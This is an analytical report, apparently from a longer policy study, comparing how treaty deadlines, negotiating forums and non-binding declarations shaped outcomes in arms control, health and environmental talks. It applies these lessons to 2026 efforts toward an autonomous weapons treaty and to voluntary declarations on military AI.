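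The bargaining in Dublin was settled in the last days, as the laboratory results would suggest. Some allies of the United States obtained an article that lets them fight beside American forces that still use cluster munitions. The treaty's definition excludes munitions with fewer than ten bomblets if they meet several technical conditions, such as each bomblet being able to detect a single target. Britain had hoped to keep some of its stock, but two days before the end the prime minister, Gordon Brown, announced that it would give the weapons up. The deadline put pressure on Britain because it wanted to be in the treaty, but it put none on Russia, China and the United States, which had stayed away.

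### The biological weapons protocol, from mandate to collapse

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 lacks a verification system. In 1994 its parties set up an Ad Hoc Group, open to all of them, to draft a binding protocol that would add one. In 1996 their review conference asked the group to finish as soon as possible before the next review conference, due in 2001. The parties had set the date themselves, for a conference that was certain to take place, much as the CCW parties did with the GGE's 2026 deadline. Like the GGE, the Ad Hoc Group worked by consensus.

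In 1997 the group negotiating an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention began work on a common rolling text. The draft grew to hundreds of pages, with brackets around the words that states disputed. Inspections posed a difficulty that landmines do not, because the same laboratory equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon, and pharmaceutical companies feared that inspectors would expose trade secrets. Many brackets remained by early 2001, and the group's chair, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, wrote a complete compromise text and circulated it that spring.

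The group met in July 2001 to settle on a final version. On 25 July the American representative, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support Tóth's text and that further changes would not fix the problem. His government argued that the inspections would not catch cheats but would put its biodefence work and its companies' secrets at risk. Several other delegations also disliked parts of the text, and the American refusal spared them from having to say whether they would have accepted it. The group ended its last session without an agreed report.

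When the review conference opened that November, it had no protocol to adopt. On its last day the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the parties suspended the conference for a year to avoid a complete breakdown. In November 2002 they agreed on a modest programme of yearly meetings about national measures, such as laws and the security of dangerous germs, but they never revived the group.

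The United States had little to lose if the deadline passed, because it would still have its biodefence programme and a convention that bound others, and would face no inspectors. Supporters could have carried on without the United States, but a verification system that did not cover the world's largest biotechnology industry would have been much weaker, and they had not prepared another forum. The deadline did make Tóth produce a complete text. It also brought the US refusal into the open, after years in which delegates could treat the disagreements as technical.

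### Treaties that supporters finished in the General Assembly

The nuclear test ban and the Arms Trade Treaty met the same obstacle, but their supporters could use another forum. The 1996 deadline for the test ban came out of a bargain over the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. That treaty had a first term of 25 years, and in 1995 its parties had to decide whether to extend it. The nuclear powers wanted a permanent extension, and as part of the decision the parties agreed that the Conference on Disarmament should finish a test ban no later than 1996. The nuclear-armed states in the treaty had an interest in being seen to keep that promise, although China and France continued testing for a time.

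India, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, blocked the text of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the Conference on Disarmament in August 1996. It wanted the nuclear powers to commit to disarming by a set date, and it objected to a clause that kept the treaty from taking effect until India ratified it. Australia took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. States began signing two weeks later, so the supporters met their deadline.

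To move the text to New York, supporters had to keep the clause that India disliked unchanged, because Russia, China and Britain had wanted it. Under that clause, the ban enters into force only after 44 named states have ratified it, and several have not, including the United States, China, India and Pakistan. India could not stop the others from adopting the treaty, but its refusal to ratify can keep the treaty from taking effect.

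The General Assembly scheduled a four-week conference for July 2012 to negotiate the Arms Trade Treaty, which sets conditions for exporting conventional weapons. The United States had agreed to take part only if the conference worked by consensus. On the final day the American delegation said it needed more time, and others, including Russia, agreed. That autumn the treaty's supporters asked the Assembly for a second conference in March 2013, again under consensus. This time the resolution kept the subject on the Assembly's agenda and asked for a report as soon as the conference ended.

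On 28 March Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the text. Supporters sent it to the Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions, including Russia, China and India. The text had also improved in the eight months between the conferences. The July draft asked exporters only to consider ways of keeping their weapons from contributing to violence against women, whereas the final treaty obliges them to weigh that risk before they approve a sale. But ammunition still falls under fewer of the treaty's provisions than the weapons that fire it.

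The extra time changed the position of the United States, which had asked for the delay in July and voted for the treaty in April. Iran, North Korea and Syria would probably have objected at any date, and it took a vote to adopt the treaty over their objections.

### The plastics treaty and the Pandemic Agreement in 2026

In March 2022 the UN Environment Assembly opened negotiations on a binding treaty against plastic pollution, aiming to finish by the end of 2024. CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026) reports that the negotiators missed that deadline. They have disputed the voting rules from early on. The draft rules allow decisions by a two-thirds majority as a last resort, but Saudi Arabia, Russia and others insist on consensus, and the negotiators have never taken a substantive vote.

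At the plastics treaty meeting in Busan in late 2024, which was meant to be the last, more than 100 countries supported a limit on plastic production. Oil-producing states opposed it, and the talks ended without a treaty. At the resumed session in Geneva in August 2025, the chair circulated a much weaker draft in the last days. Many governments that wanted a strong treaty called it unacceptable, and so did some that wanted less. Like campaigners on autonomous weapons in November 2026, supporters of a strong treaty had to choose between a weak text and none, and they chose to leave without a treaty.

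The negotiations have since continued in smaller meetings. In September 2026 heads of delegation met for four days in Bangkok to prepare a new version of the chair's informal draft, as Anews reported in *Bangkok talks seek to bridge divisions over global plastics treaty* (2026). Fourteen Pacific island states asked for stronger provisions on production, chemicals and finance. The organisers kept out observers and the press, and Greenpeace Thailand objected. Other groups that want a strong treaty have made similar complaints, according to Eco-Business' *As plastic talks move behind closed doors, observers worry*.

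By early December the chair, Julio Cordano of Chile, had issued the revised draft. Ocean Conservancy, an American environmental group, condemned it in a press release, *A Gut Punch*, for giving up on reducing plastics. The draft's scope excludes at least some hydrocarbons, the raw material of most plastics. Heads of delegation are to meet again in January, and formal negotiations are to resume in Nairobi in March 2027, more than two years after the original deadline. Cordano has said that a deal is possible there. Any deal may well be narrower than the majority wanted in Busan, though the draft is informal and could still change.

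In late 2021, the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) decided to negotiate an agreement on preparing for pandemics and to finish by their annual assembly in May 2024. They missed that deadline, extended it by a year, and adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo'* (2026), a story by the American public radio station KBIA, reports that they got the votes only by putting off the most contentious details. The headline is wrong about signatures, because no state can sign the agreement until those details are settled.

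They concern a bargain between richer and poorer countries. Laboratories would quickly share samples and genetic data of dangerous new pathogens, and in return manufacturers would provide vaccines, tests and drugs to WHO. The wealthy countries want scientists to have easy access to the data, as they did in January 2020, when Chinese researchers published the genome of the new coronavirus. Poorer countries had to wait for vaccines during the pandemic, and some of them want to keep the data in a database open only to users who register and sign a contract with WHO. The member states left all this to an annex.

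WHO member states had planned to adopt the annex in May 2026, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026) from Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement. They missed that deadline and moved it to May 2027, a goal that WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) confirmed in November. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* reports nine rounds of negotiations since July 2025 without agreement, with more to follow in January, February and March. Anne-Claire Amprou of France, one of the co-chairs, called the latest round "remarkably constructive".

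WHO's member states adopted a text by the 2025 deadline, but Deutschlandfunk's *Ebola-Epidemie im Kongo* (2026) points out that governments cannot ratify it until they agree on the annex. The agreement therefore bound no one during the Ebola epidemic in the Congo. Postponing the annex also changed the bargaining. Before May 2025, poorer countries could withhold their support for the whole agreement until they had firm guarantees. Afterwards they could withhold only their consent to the annex, which is still a strong position because the agreement cannot take effect without it.

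*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that a few delegations at the September round saw no reason to rush, given what was at stake. Ramakrishnan writes for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that supports the poorer countries' demands, so the people he spoke to may have been more patient than most. But his account suggests that delay can also benefit a treaty's supporters, because a state that wants a stronger annex can prefer a late one to a weak one.

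### Does control of the forum explain the results?

The seven cases fit fairly well with the hypothesis that deadlines are met when those who set them also control the forum. Canada and Norway chose the meetings, the participants and the voting rules, and their treaties were ready on time. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention and the UN Environment Assembly set dates for talks that any determined objector could stop, and those dates were missed. Supporters of the test ban and arms trade treaties succeeded after they moved to a forum where they had the votes. Guterres and Spoljaric, who set the 2026 date for an autonomous weapons treaty, did not control a forum.

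The Pandemic Agreement fits this pattern less well. WHO's assembly can adopt a treaty by a two-thirds majority, so no single state could have blocked the agreement, but the negotiators still missed their first deadline. They sought consensus because an agreement on sharing vaccines has little value without the countries that make them. Supporters with enough votes to adopt a treaty must also be willing to use them.

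Even a majority that has voted once may not hold. In April 2025 the member states of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, approved a plan to cut ships' greenhouse gas emissions, with adoption due that October. Adoption required the support of two-thirds of the relevant parties. After the United States threatened supporters with tariffs and other penalties, a simple majority voted to adjourn for a year. PortNews' *IMO ends London decarbonisation talks with Net-Zero concerns unresolved* reported that negotiators had still not settled the main concerns in September 2026, with the adjourned session due to resume on 4 December. When they met again on 30 November, the agency's head asked them for a measure "agreed by all", which is more than the rules required, according to PortNews' *IMO chief tells delegates to deliver global greenhouse gas measure* (2026).

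In 1991 the Conference on Disarmament, which decides by consensus, told its chemical weapons negotiators to aim for a final agreement by 1992. They met that date with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which included a detailed system of inspections. The United States and Russia both wanted the treaty, and the American president, George H. W. Bush, had called for a quick conclusion. This case suggests that consensus rules prevent a body from meeting a deadline only when a state that can block would rather have no treaty. Control of the forum matters because it makes that state's preference less important.

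The evidence has other weaknesses. There are only seven cases, and anyone who picks them today already knows how they ended. The sample omits negotiations that never set a date and obscure treaties that were finished on time. The easier subjects may also have gone to the more favorable forums. Most armies could fight without anti-personnel mines, and a ban on an object is simpler to write than rules for a vaccine market or a biology laboratory. Canada's date may have worked because a ban was already within reach when Axworthy announced the date. If so, the date shortened the negotiation but did not make the treaty possible.

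Deadlines can also make agreements worse. In *Time to Agree*, Pinfari (2010) compared 68 negotiations over territorial conflicts and found that agreements lasted longer where negotiators had been under little or no time pressure. Peace talks differ from arms treaties because the parties may resume fighting, and the finding may partly reflect mediators imposing deadlines on the conflicts that were already the hardest to settle. But the test ban had a similar problem. Its supporters met their deadline with a clause that has kept the treaty out of force for thirty years.

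### After a missed date

How much a missed deadline harms a campaign depends on who set the date. When a mandate sets it, states must decide whether to adopt a text, extend the talks or let them lapse, and campaigners can try to influence that decision and journalists can report it. When only the campaign has set the date, as with the Global Call, governments can let it pass without responding. The Global Call's organisers could lose credibility when they name their next date, but they would not lose a negotiation, because none has started.

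Missing an official deadline can do much more harm. After 2001, the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention lost the only body that was drafting a verification system. The plastics talks have continued, but observers have less access to them, and the latest draft disappoints many who wanted a strong treaty. Opponents also learn from a missed deadline how much resistance it takes to make supporters wait.

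Resetting the deadline worked for the Arms Trade Treaty, but conditions were favourable. Supporters already had a nearly complete text, the new deadline was only eight months away, and the UN General Assembly could vote if consensus failed again. The World Health Organization extended its deadline by a year and reached an agreement by leaving out the part that was delaying it, but has since had to extend the deadline for that part. In both cases governments chose a particular meeting at which they would have to adopt something.

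Resetting deadlines without changing anything else did not bring the Doha round of world trade talks to a conclusion. Trade ministers launched the round in 2001 and promised to finish by the start of 2005. They missed that date and later ones, and on the round's tenth anniversary VoxEU's *Why do trade negotiations take so long* reported "no end in sight". By 2015 ministers could not agree to reaffirm its mandate. Countries had meanwhile made many regional trade deals, so they had less to lose if the round failed. A campaign that keeps renewing its deadline faces the same risk, because governments adjust to having no treaty while they wait.

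Campaigners who need a quick result could also ask for an agreement that expires. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, 2015) examined a random sample of international agreements in different fields and found that open-ended ones took twice as long to negotiate as those with an end date and other short-term agreements. Governments presumably bargain less hard over terms that they can revisit soon, though part of the difference may arise because states put end dates on agreements that were easy to reach anyway. An end date gives opponents a chance to leave, but it can also help those who want more, as in 1995, when the expiry of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's first term helped them obtain the date for the test ban.

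## Whether partial outcomes lead to binding rules or replace them

When a conference misses its deadline for a treaty, delegates usually adopt something weaker, such as a declaration, a list of principles or a framework without the treaty's hardest parts. Supporters of the treaty then disagree about whether this has brought it any closer. International lawyers call such texts "soft law". Some have become treaties within a few years, while others have gone decades without a treaty following.

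### How a weak text can become law

Kenneth Abbott, a lawyer, and Duncan Snidal, a political scientist, set out the usual vocabulary in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000). They grade agreements by obligation (whether the text binds), precision (how exactly it defines the conduct) and delegation (whether a third party such as a court or inspectorate interprets or enforces it). An agreement that is weak on any of these is soft to that extent, so even a treaty can be soft. The Global Call for AI Red Lines demands an agreement that is strong on all three.

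Abbott and Snidal (2009) argue in *Pathways to international cooperation* that states often start with a weak agreement because they are uncertain. They may not know how serious the problem is, what other governments can deliver, or how voters will react. A weak agreement lets each government commit only as far as it is comfortable while it finds out. Abbott and Snidal describe three routes to stronger cooperation. A general framework treaty can gain detailed rules, an agreement among a few states can gain members, and a non-binding text can become law.

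On the last of these routes, the early text lets negotiators settle the vocabulary while little is at stake, so that they need not fight over definitions when they draft a treaty. The officials, lawyers and engineers who meet to discuss the text also get to know each other, and can later write quickly. Finally, a government that has publicly endorsed the aim has to explain why it refuses to be bound by it. This is probably the weakest of the three effects, because a new government can easily disown its predecessor's endorsement.

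### How it can take the place of law

A government that opposes a treaty can also use a weak text to resist one. It endorses the text, tells its public that it has acted, and answers calls for a treaty by saying that states should first carry out what they have already agreed. Ministers and journalists move on to other subjects. The coalition behind the treaty may also split, since some members will be content with the weak text.

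Most earlier scholars studied how soft and hard law support each other, but Shaffer and Pollack (2010) argued in *Hard vs. Soft Law* that governments also use one to undermine the other. Shaffer and Pollack expect soft law to lead smoothly to hard law only where the most powerful states broadly agree on policy, and they suspect that the more optimistic studies drew too many of their examples from such cases.

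Their explanation is that governments frequently want different deals, because each set of terms burdens different countries. Governments then look for a forum that favours their own terms and produce rival texts there. Lawyers often treat international cooperation instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone wants the same deal and fears only that others will cheat, a problem that monitoring solves.

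Shaffer and Pollack give the example of trade in films. The European Union could not get the general exemption for culture it wanted in world trade law, so European governments adopted a declaration on cultural diversity in the Council of Europe in 2000. UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, adopted a similar declaration in 2001 and a binding convention in 2005, which only the United States and Israel opposed. The non-binding texts did lead to a treaty, but its members promise little more than their "best efforts", and its main use is to help European governments argue for a loose reading of trade rules that already bind them.

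This example concerns commerce, and weapons might be different, but Shaffer and Pollack (2011) later found the same behaviour in two security cases. In one, governments used declarations about a "responsibility to protect" populations from atrocities to weaken the established ban on the use of force.

Shaffer and Pollack also expect governments in conflict to bargain over a soft text as hard as they would over a treaty, which removes the speed and frankness that make soft law attractive. The GGE's last session went much this way, with governments quarrelling over verbs in a text that bound no one. When campaigners describe a declaration more confidently as a step towards law, they give opponents more reason to fight it.

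Abbott and Snidal stress that states often prefer soft law on its merits, because it is quicker to negotiate and easier to revise, so a text that never becomes a treaty has not necessarily failed. But what followed the text matters most to a campaign that wants binding rules.

### Outer space and the ozone layer

In December 1961, four years after the first satellite launch, the UN General Assembly stated its first two principles for outer space: international law applies there, and states may explore it freely but may not appropriate it. In October 1963 it endorsed an understanding between the United States and the Soviet Union not to station nuclear weapons in space. That December it adopted the *Declaration of Legal Principles Governing the Activities of States* (1963) without a vote.

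The Soviet Union submitted a draft treaty in June 1966, the United States submitted its own a day later, and the Assembly approved an agreed text that December. It opened for signature in January 1967. UNOOSA's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* describes the treaty as "largely based" on the declaration, with a few additions. Kolosov (1997), in *Background and History of the Outer Space Treaties*, thought it could hardly have come about otherwise. Six months of drafting looks short, given that the two superpowers still had real differences. The Soviet Union wanted to allow only states to operate in space, and the United States wanted room for private companies. They compromised by making governments responsible for whatever their companies did.

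But the superpowers also wanted this treaty. According to *SPS International Agreements*, a 1978 report on space law, it could have taken longer if they had not been willing to press for it. Neither had a claim on the Moon to give up, and each had reason to worry that the other might make one. The declaration probably did more to shorten the negotiation than to make the superpowers want one.

The same UN committee spent most of the 1970s on an agreement that declared the Moon's natural resources "the common heritage of mankind", but without that wish the well-prepared text achieved little. The United States and the Soviet Union were among the last to accept the text, and neither signed it. By the end of 1995 it had nine parties, Kolosov notes. The committee had more success with a modest measure that began as a voluntary practice. From 1962 governments reported their launches to the UN because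 the Assembly had asked them to, and the Registration Convention of 1974 made this a duty for its parties, which came to include the main launching states.

To protect the ozone layer, states first agreed on a framework treaty. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 was binding, but its members promised only "appropriate measures" and cooperation in research. ADST, an American association that records diplomats' recollections, describes it as a simple framework that "said very little about emissions". Experts had also been drafting a protocol on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators that were damaging the ozone layer, but had not finished it by then.

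The delegates addressed this gap in a separate, non-binding resolution, which UNEP's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985) reproduces. They asked the UN's environment programme to convene a working group to continue work on the protocol, and authorised it to call a diplomatic conference, "if possible in 1987", to adopt the result. They also appealed for funds for the protocol, asked governments to sponsor a workshop on the costs and effects of different controls, and urged all states to limit CFC emissions in the meantime.

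European industry opposed the resolution and many governments were lukewarm, according to *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), a Central College student essay that draws on a book by the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick. Denmark, West Germany and the Netherlands helped pass it, and Mostafa Tolba, the head of the environment programme, won over developing countries. Twenty-four states signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987.

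Much of the credit for the binding limits on CFCs belongs to events outside the Vienna conference's control. Two months after the conference, British scientists published evidence of severe ozone loss over Antarctica, and in 1986 DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, came out in favour of international limits. According to Shaffer and Pollack, the United States led and the Europeans accepted binding limits once they were persuaded. Because of the resolution, a working group was already drafting and a conference was already expected when opinions changed.

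### Cyberspace and human cloning

In 2015 experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace in peacetime. Under these norms, states should not, for example, damage another country's critical infrastructure, attack its computer emergency teams or knowingly let others launch attacks from their territory. That December the General Assembly called on all states to follow the norms. In the same month hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

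Since then, the Assembly has set up two rival groups on the subject, followed by a single one open to all states. Governments have reaffirmed the eleven norms several times, and in 2025 they agreed to make the forum permanent. But no treaty on state conduct in cyberspace has followed, and the 2024 cybercrime convention is about criminals and police cooperation.

Here the objectors do cite the nonbinding text. Russia has asked for a treaty for years, and the United States and its allies reply that existing law and the agreed norms are enough, a position similar to the one Russia and the United States now take on autonomous weapons. But Western governments had rejected Russia's proposals well before 2015 because they feared that such a treaty would give legal cover to state control of information. The norms gave them another argument but are probably not the reason there is no treaty. Governments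 also cite the norms when they publicly accuse others of attacks, a modest use that they would not otherwise have.

The history of the cloning declaration is more awkward for the red-lines campaign. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* lists the 2005 UN Declaration on Human Cloning as an example of successful cooperation and says that it "established a crucial global norm". But France and Germany had proposed something stronger in 2001, a convention against reproductive cloning, meaning the cloning of a baby. Almost no government was in favour of that practice.

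The proposal failed because Costa Rica, with American support, also wanted to prohibit the cloning of embryos for medical research, which Belgium, Britain, China and others would not accept. In November 2003 the Assembly's legal committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the matter. In March 2005 the Assembly settled for a declaration, passed by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions, that asked states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". Opponents of embryo research could read this as a complete ban, while Britain could announce that its research would continue.

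The Assembly created no body to follow up the declaration and set no date to return to it. UNESCO's bioethics committee later took up the subject again, but no convention resulted. Many countries forbid reproductive cloning, but much of that law is older than the declaration, and a Council of Europe protocol had already bound some European states to a ban. The declaration therefore restated, less clearly, a norm that largely existed already. The French and German proposal is the better precedent for a red-lines campaign to study, because it shows how a ban that nearly everyone accepts can fail when some supporters tie it to one that many reject.

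### Lasers and landmines at the same conference

The CCW's first review conference produced a complete ban on blinding lasers and a result on landmines so weak that many governments sought another forum. It opened in Vienna in September 1995, mainly to revise the protocol on landmines. On 13 October the parties adopted a new protocol that prohibits using laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, or transferring them to anyone. It does not cover lasers that measure distances or guide bombs, even if they sometimes injure eyes.

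This narrowness made the ban acceptable to the armies concerned. The Pentagon had announced a similar policy weeks earlier, and Russia, China, India and the United States have all since joined the protocol. No non-binding declaration preceded the ban, although the ICRC had held a series of meetings with doctors, lawyers and military specialists from 1989 to 1991. Evidently, the network of experts that a declaration should create, according to soft-law theory, can form without one.

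The conference deadlocked on landmines, and the parties finished only in May 1996, at a resumed session in Geneva. The revised protocol requires anti-personnel mines to be detectable, and requires those laid outside fenced and monitored areas to destroy or deactivate themselves. States could take up to nine years to comply with some of these rules. By then, about forty governments favoured a complete ban, and the result convinced many of them that they would not get one in the CCW. The Canadian initiative followed within months.

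The poor result helped the campaign because campaigners had many supporters, a clear alternative and a government willing to act as host. The result also remained useful in itself, because the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and South Korea have never joined the Mine Ban Treaty but are all bound by the 1996 protocol. If campaigners had persuaded their governments to block the protocol, these countries would have been left with older and weaker limits.

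### Voluntary declarations on military AI

While the CCW talks continued, governments produced a separate series of non-binding texts on military AI as a whole, from logistics and intelligence to targeting. The Netherlands and South Korea co-hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed its short "call to action". A similar number endorsed a "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not.

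The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 states present endorsed the outcome at the summit, and the United States and China both declined, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). More governments joined later, and *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 45, still well below the totals for the earlier summits. Russia, India and Israel are also absent from the list.

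Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some governments wary of signing joint texts. Yasmin Afina of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, who advised on the process, also told Reuters that some were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, spoke of a "prisoner's dilemma" between responsible limits and the fear of falling behind. A Chinese commentator quoted in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* thought that "responsible use" was too vague and that the framework could entrench the West's technological lead. Better monitoring would not settle his objections, because they concern the terms themselves.

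The text that these governments found too concrete contains no prohibition. In its "Pathways to Action", REAIM (2026) invites states and companies to "consider" risk assessments, "promote" robust testing and "encourage" each government to name a responsible official. States should share information about their policies where national security permits, and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis. The firmest limit is that AI systems advising commanders should support human judgement, not replace it. The participants took note of the GGE's work but did not call for a treaty. They asked future hosts to build on the text but did not name a host or a date.

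In the Seoul blueprint, states agreed that it was crucial to keep human control over all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. This commitment was the nearest thing to an AI red line in the series, but the 2026 text omits it and does not contain the word "nuclear".

Much the same happened in the parallel American initiative. IET's *Global summit calls for responsible use of AI in the military* reported that Bonnie Jenkins, a senior State Department official, presented a *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* during the Hague summit and invited other states to join. The February version included human control over nuclear decisions, but the State Department left it out of the version it opened to other governments that November. Endorsements then came quickly. Amber Wang reported in the South China Morning Post that 45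 countries had joined, without China, and by March 2024 there were 54, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).

At that March meeting, 161 participants from 60 countries planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. The declaration thus had more organisation behind it than the REAIM texts, and CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) described it as "a blueprint for a growing consensus". As of early December 2026, no later plenary or published result from the working groups is known. A voluntary initiative that depends on one government is vulnerable to a change of administration, and the US administration that took office in January 2025 had little interest in the declaration.

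Some evidence suggests that these declarations changed later discussion. The Netherlands and South Korea took the subject from REAIM to the General Assembly, which has adopted two resolutions on military AI. A commission of experts that grew out of the first summit wrote a report on responsible design, and HCSS's *GC REAIM at the REAIM 2026 Summit* (2026) notes that governments cited it in A Coruña. HCSS, a Dutch research centre, has an interest in the commission's success, but governments did cite the report. So far, these efforts have produced only more non-binding texts.

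Treaty campaigners feared that these voluntary texts would drain support from binding rules. There is little evidence that this happened, since the votes in the First Committee held steady. Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama endorsed the A Coruña text and, eight months later, co-sponsored the proposal for a protocol. But Spain's list of endorsers also includes Britain, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye, which EU diplomats accused of resisting binding rules in November. Observers can apparently learn almost nothing about a government's attitude to a treaty from its signing a voluntary declaration on military AI, because signing requires equally little of supporters and opponents.

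### What separated the texts that led somewhere

Three features might explain why some of these texts had successors: a named prohibition, a date for the next step, and a body with work to do. The table compares these features and the attitude of the strongest states.

| Text | Named prohibition | Date for a next step | Body with work to do | Did the strongest states want binding rules? | What followed |
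|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer space declaration, 1963 | Yes, on claiming territory | No | Yes | Yes | Treaty in 1967 |
| Vienna Convention and resolution, 1985 | No | Yes, 1987 | Yes | Divided, then yes | Montreal Protocol in 1987 |
| Landmine protocol, 1996 | Only on some mines | Yes, a review in 2001 | Yearly meetings | Not a full ban | A ban in another forum in 1997 |
| Cloning declaration, 2005 | Yes, but ambiguous | No | No | Divided on scope | No treaty |
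| Cyber norms, 2015 | Several, all voluntary | No | Yes | Divided on terms | No treaty |
| US-led declaration on military AI, 2023 | No | No | Three working groups | No | No treaty |
| REAIM text, 2026 | No | No | No | No | Nothing yet |

No single feature guarantees a treaty. The cyber norms had both prohibitions and a succession of busy committees, and the talks on biological weapons had a drafting group and a date but collapsed. Shaffer and Pollack's condition fits the cases better, since the leading powers came to want binding rules only in the two clear successes. As with deadlines, a handful of cases cannot prove this. The features are also partly a symptom of intent, since governments that already want a treaty will readily give it a date and a working group.

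The ozone case suggests that a working group and a planned conference can help governments act on a change of position before it fades. Several European governments changed their minds between 1985 and 1987, and the working group and conference allowed the other governments to turn that change into law. A named prohibition gives drafters a sentence to put into a treaty and outsiders a way to notice a breach, whereas nobody can show that a government has failed to "consider" something. That clarity also makes it the feature governments are most likely to bargain away, as they did with the nuclear commitment.

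By this standard, the CCW's output has improved since the 2019 guiding principles, because the 2026 texts come with a few prohibitions and a reporting date, but the leading powers still don't agree. If the United States or Russia reconsiders before 2028, a group with a draft will be ready to act. If neither does, governments will probably treat the elements as they have the cyber norms, reaffirming them regularly while still disagreeing about a treaty.

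## Whether an agreement without the major powers is worth having

Governments that want a treaty can negotiate one elsewhere without waiting for the United States or Russia to change their minds. They did this with landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, accepting that the strongest military powers would stay out. Whether they would gain anything from another such treaty depends on how far it changes what its members and the absent powers do, and on whether members stay in it when they feel threatened.

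### Two ways out of a blocked forum

A General Assembly process begins with a resolution that convenes a negotiating conference and sets its subject, dates and voting rules. In December 2016, 113 states voted for a conference on banning nuclear weapons, with 35 against and 13 abstaining. The conference met for about four weeks in 2017 and adopted a treaty by 122 votes to 1. Any UN member can take part in such a conference, whether or not it has joined the CCW. On the final day of the Geneva talks in November 2026, the Egyptian delegation shouted at the chair over the exclusion of non-members, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a blog post that relays The Guardian's reporting. Egypt has signed the CCW but has not ratified it.

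Willing states can hold a separate conference without a UN vote if one government hosts it, a few others share the drafting and hold the preparatory meetings, and there is enough money, including for the travel of delegates from poorer countries. The organisers can admit only governments that accept the aim, as Canada and Norway did for the treaties on mines and cluster munitions. The UN Secretary-General can still act as the treaty's official keeper, as he does for those two.

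| | General Assembly conference | Separate conference |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed to start | A majority, or two-thirds if members treat the matter as an important question | None |
| Host | The UN, usually in New York | One willing government, often several in turn |
| Money | Mostly the UN budget | The host and a few richer supporters |
| Voting rules | Fixed by the resolution; two-thirds is the usual fallback | Proposed by the organisers and adopted by the participants |
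| Main weakness | Opponents can attend and dilute the text | Fewer states take part, and the result has less claim to speak for all |

Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty appear to have the votes to negotiate it through the General Assembly, but the 163 states that backed the First Committee's resolution in 2026 were asking the CCW to negotiate. South Africa and others want the talks to stay there, and nobody has counted how many states would vote to move them. The sponsors of the Arms Trade Treaty promised consensus in the hope of keeping a reluctant power in the talks, and the sponsors of an autonomous weapons treaty would have to resist pressure to do the same.

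The Assembly has already convened smaller meetings, neither of which had the task of drafting a treaty. In May 2025 it held its first meeting devoted to autonomous weapons, which diplomats hoped would increase the pressure on military powers that resist regulation, according to a Reuters report published by KSL, *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags*. In June 2026 the UN held a three-day exchange on military AI as a whole, also at the Assembly's request. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes it as the first of its kind under UN auspices.

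Article 8 of the CCW, the route that Stop Killer Robots recommends, would let a majority of parties call a conference open to every state. But the same article requires that conference to adopt a protocol "in the same manner as this Convention", and governments adopted the convention in 1980 without a vote. Opponents would certainly argue that a new protocol needs consensus too. Article 8 might therefore start negotiations without leading to a protocol.

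### Proposals after the November conference

The new mandate has made some supporters more willing to leave the CCW, but few want to do so immediately. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) quotes Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, who says that the parties dropped the words "prohibitions and restrictions" from the mandate at Russia's insistence and that the mandate requires the group to develop its instrument by consensus. He thinks the states most committed to binding rules are increasingly prepared to pursue them elsewhere. In his view, whether they start an "Oslo process" like Norway's depends on what the talks of 2027 and 2028 produce and on the majority's political will.

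Infocom reported that some observers and former military officials also advised states to be prepared to consider a process outside a forum that needs the consent of all 128 parties. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions and nuclear ban treaties, told The Guardian that governments can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. Norway's process on cluster munitions took 15 months. If supporters wait for the GGE's report and begin at the end of 2028, a treaty negotiated in that time would be ready in early 2030.

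No government is known to have offered to host such talks. Austria is an obvious candidate, since it held a conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna in April 2024 that more than 140 states attended. The coalition would also include some countries with an interest in the weapons. When the group ready to negotiate on the rolling text reached 46 states in November 2025, Stop Killer Robots noted that some had declared a military interest in autonomous systems.

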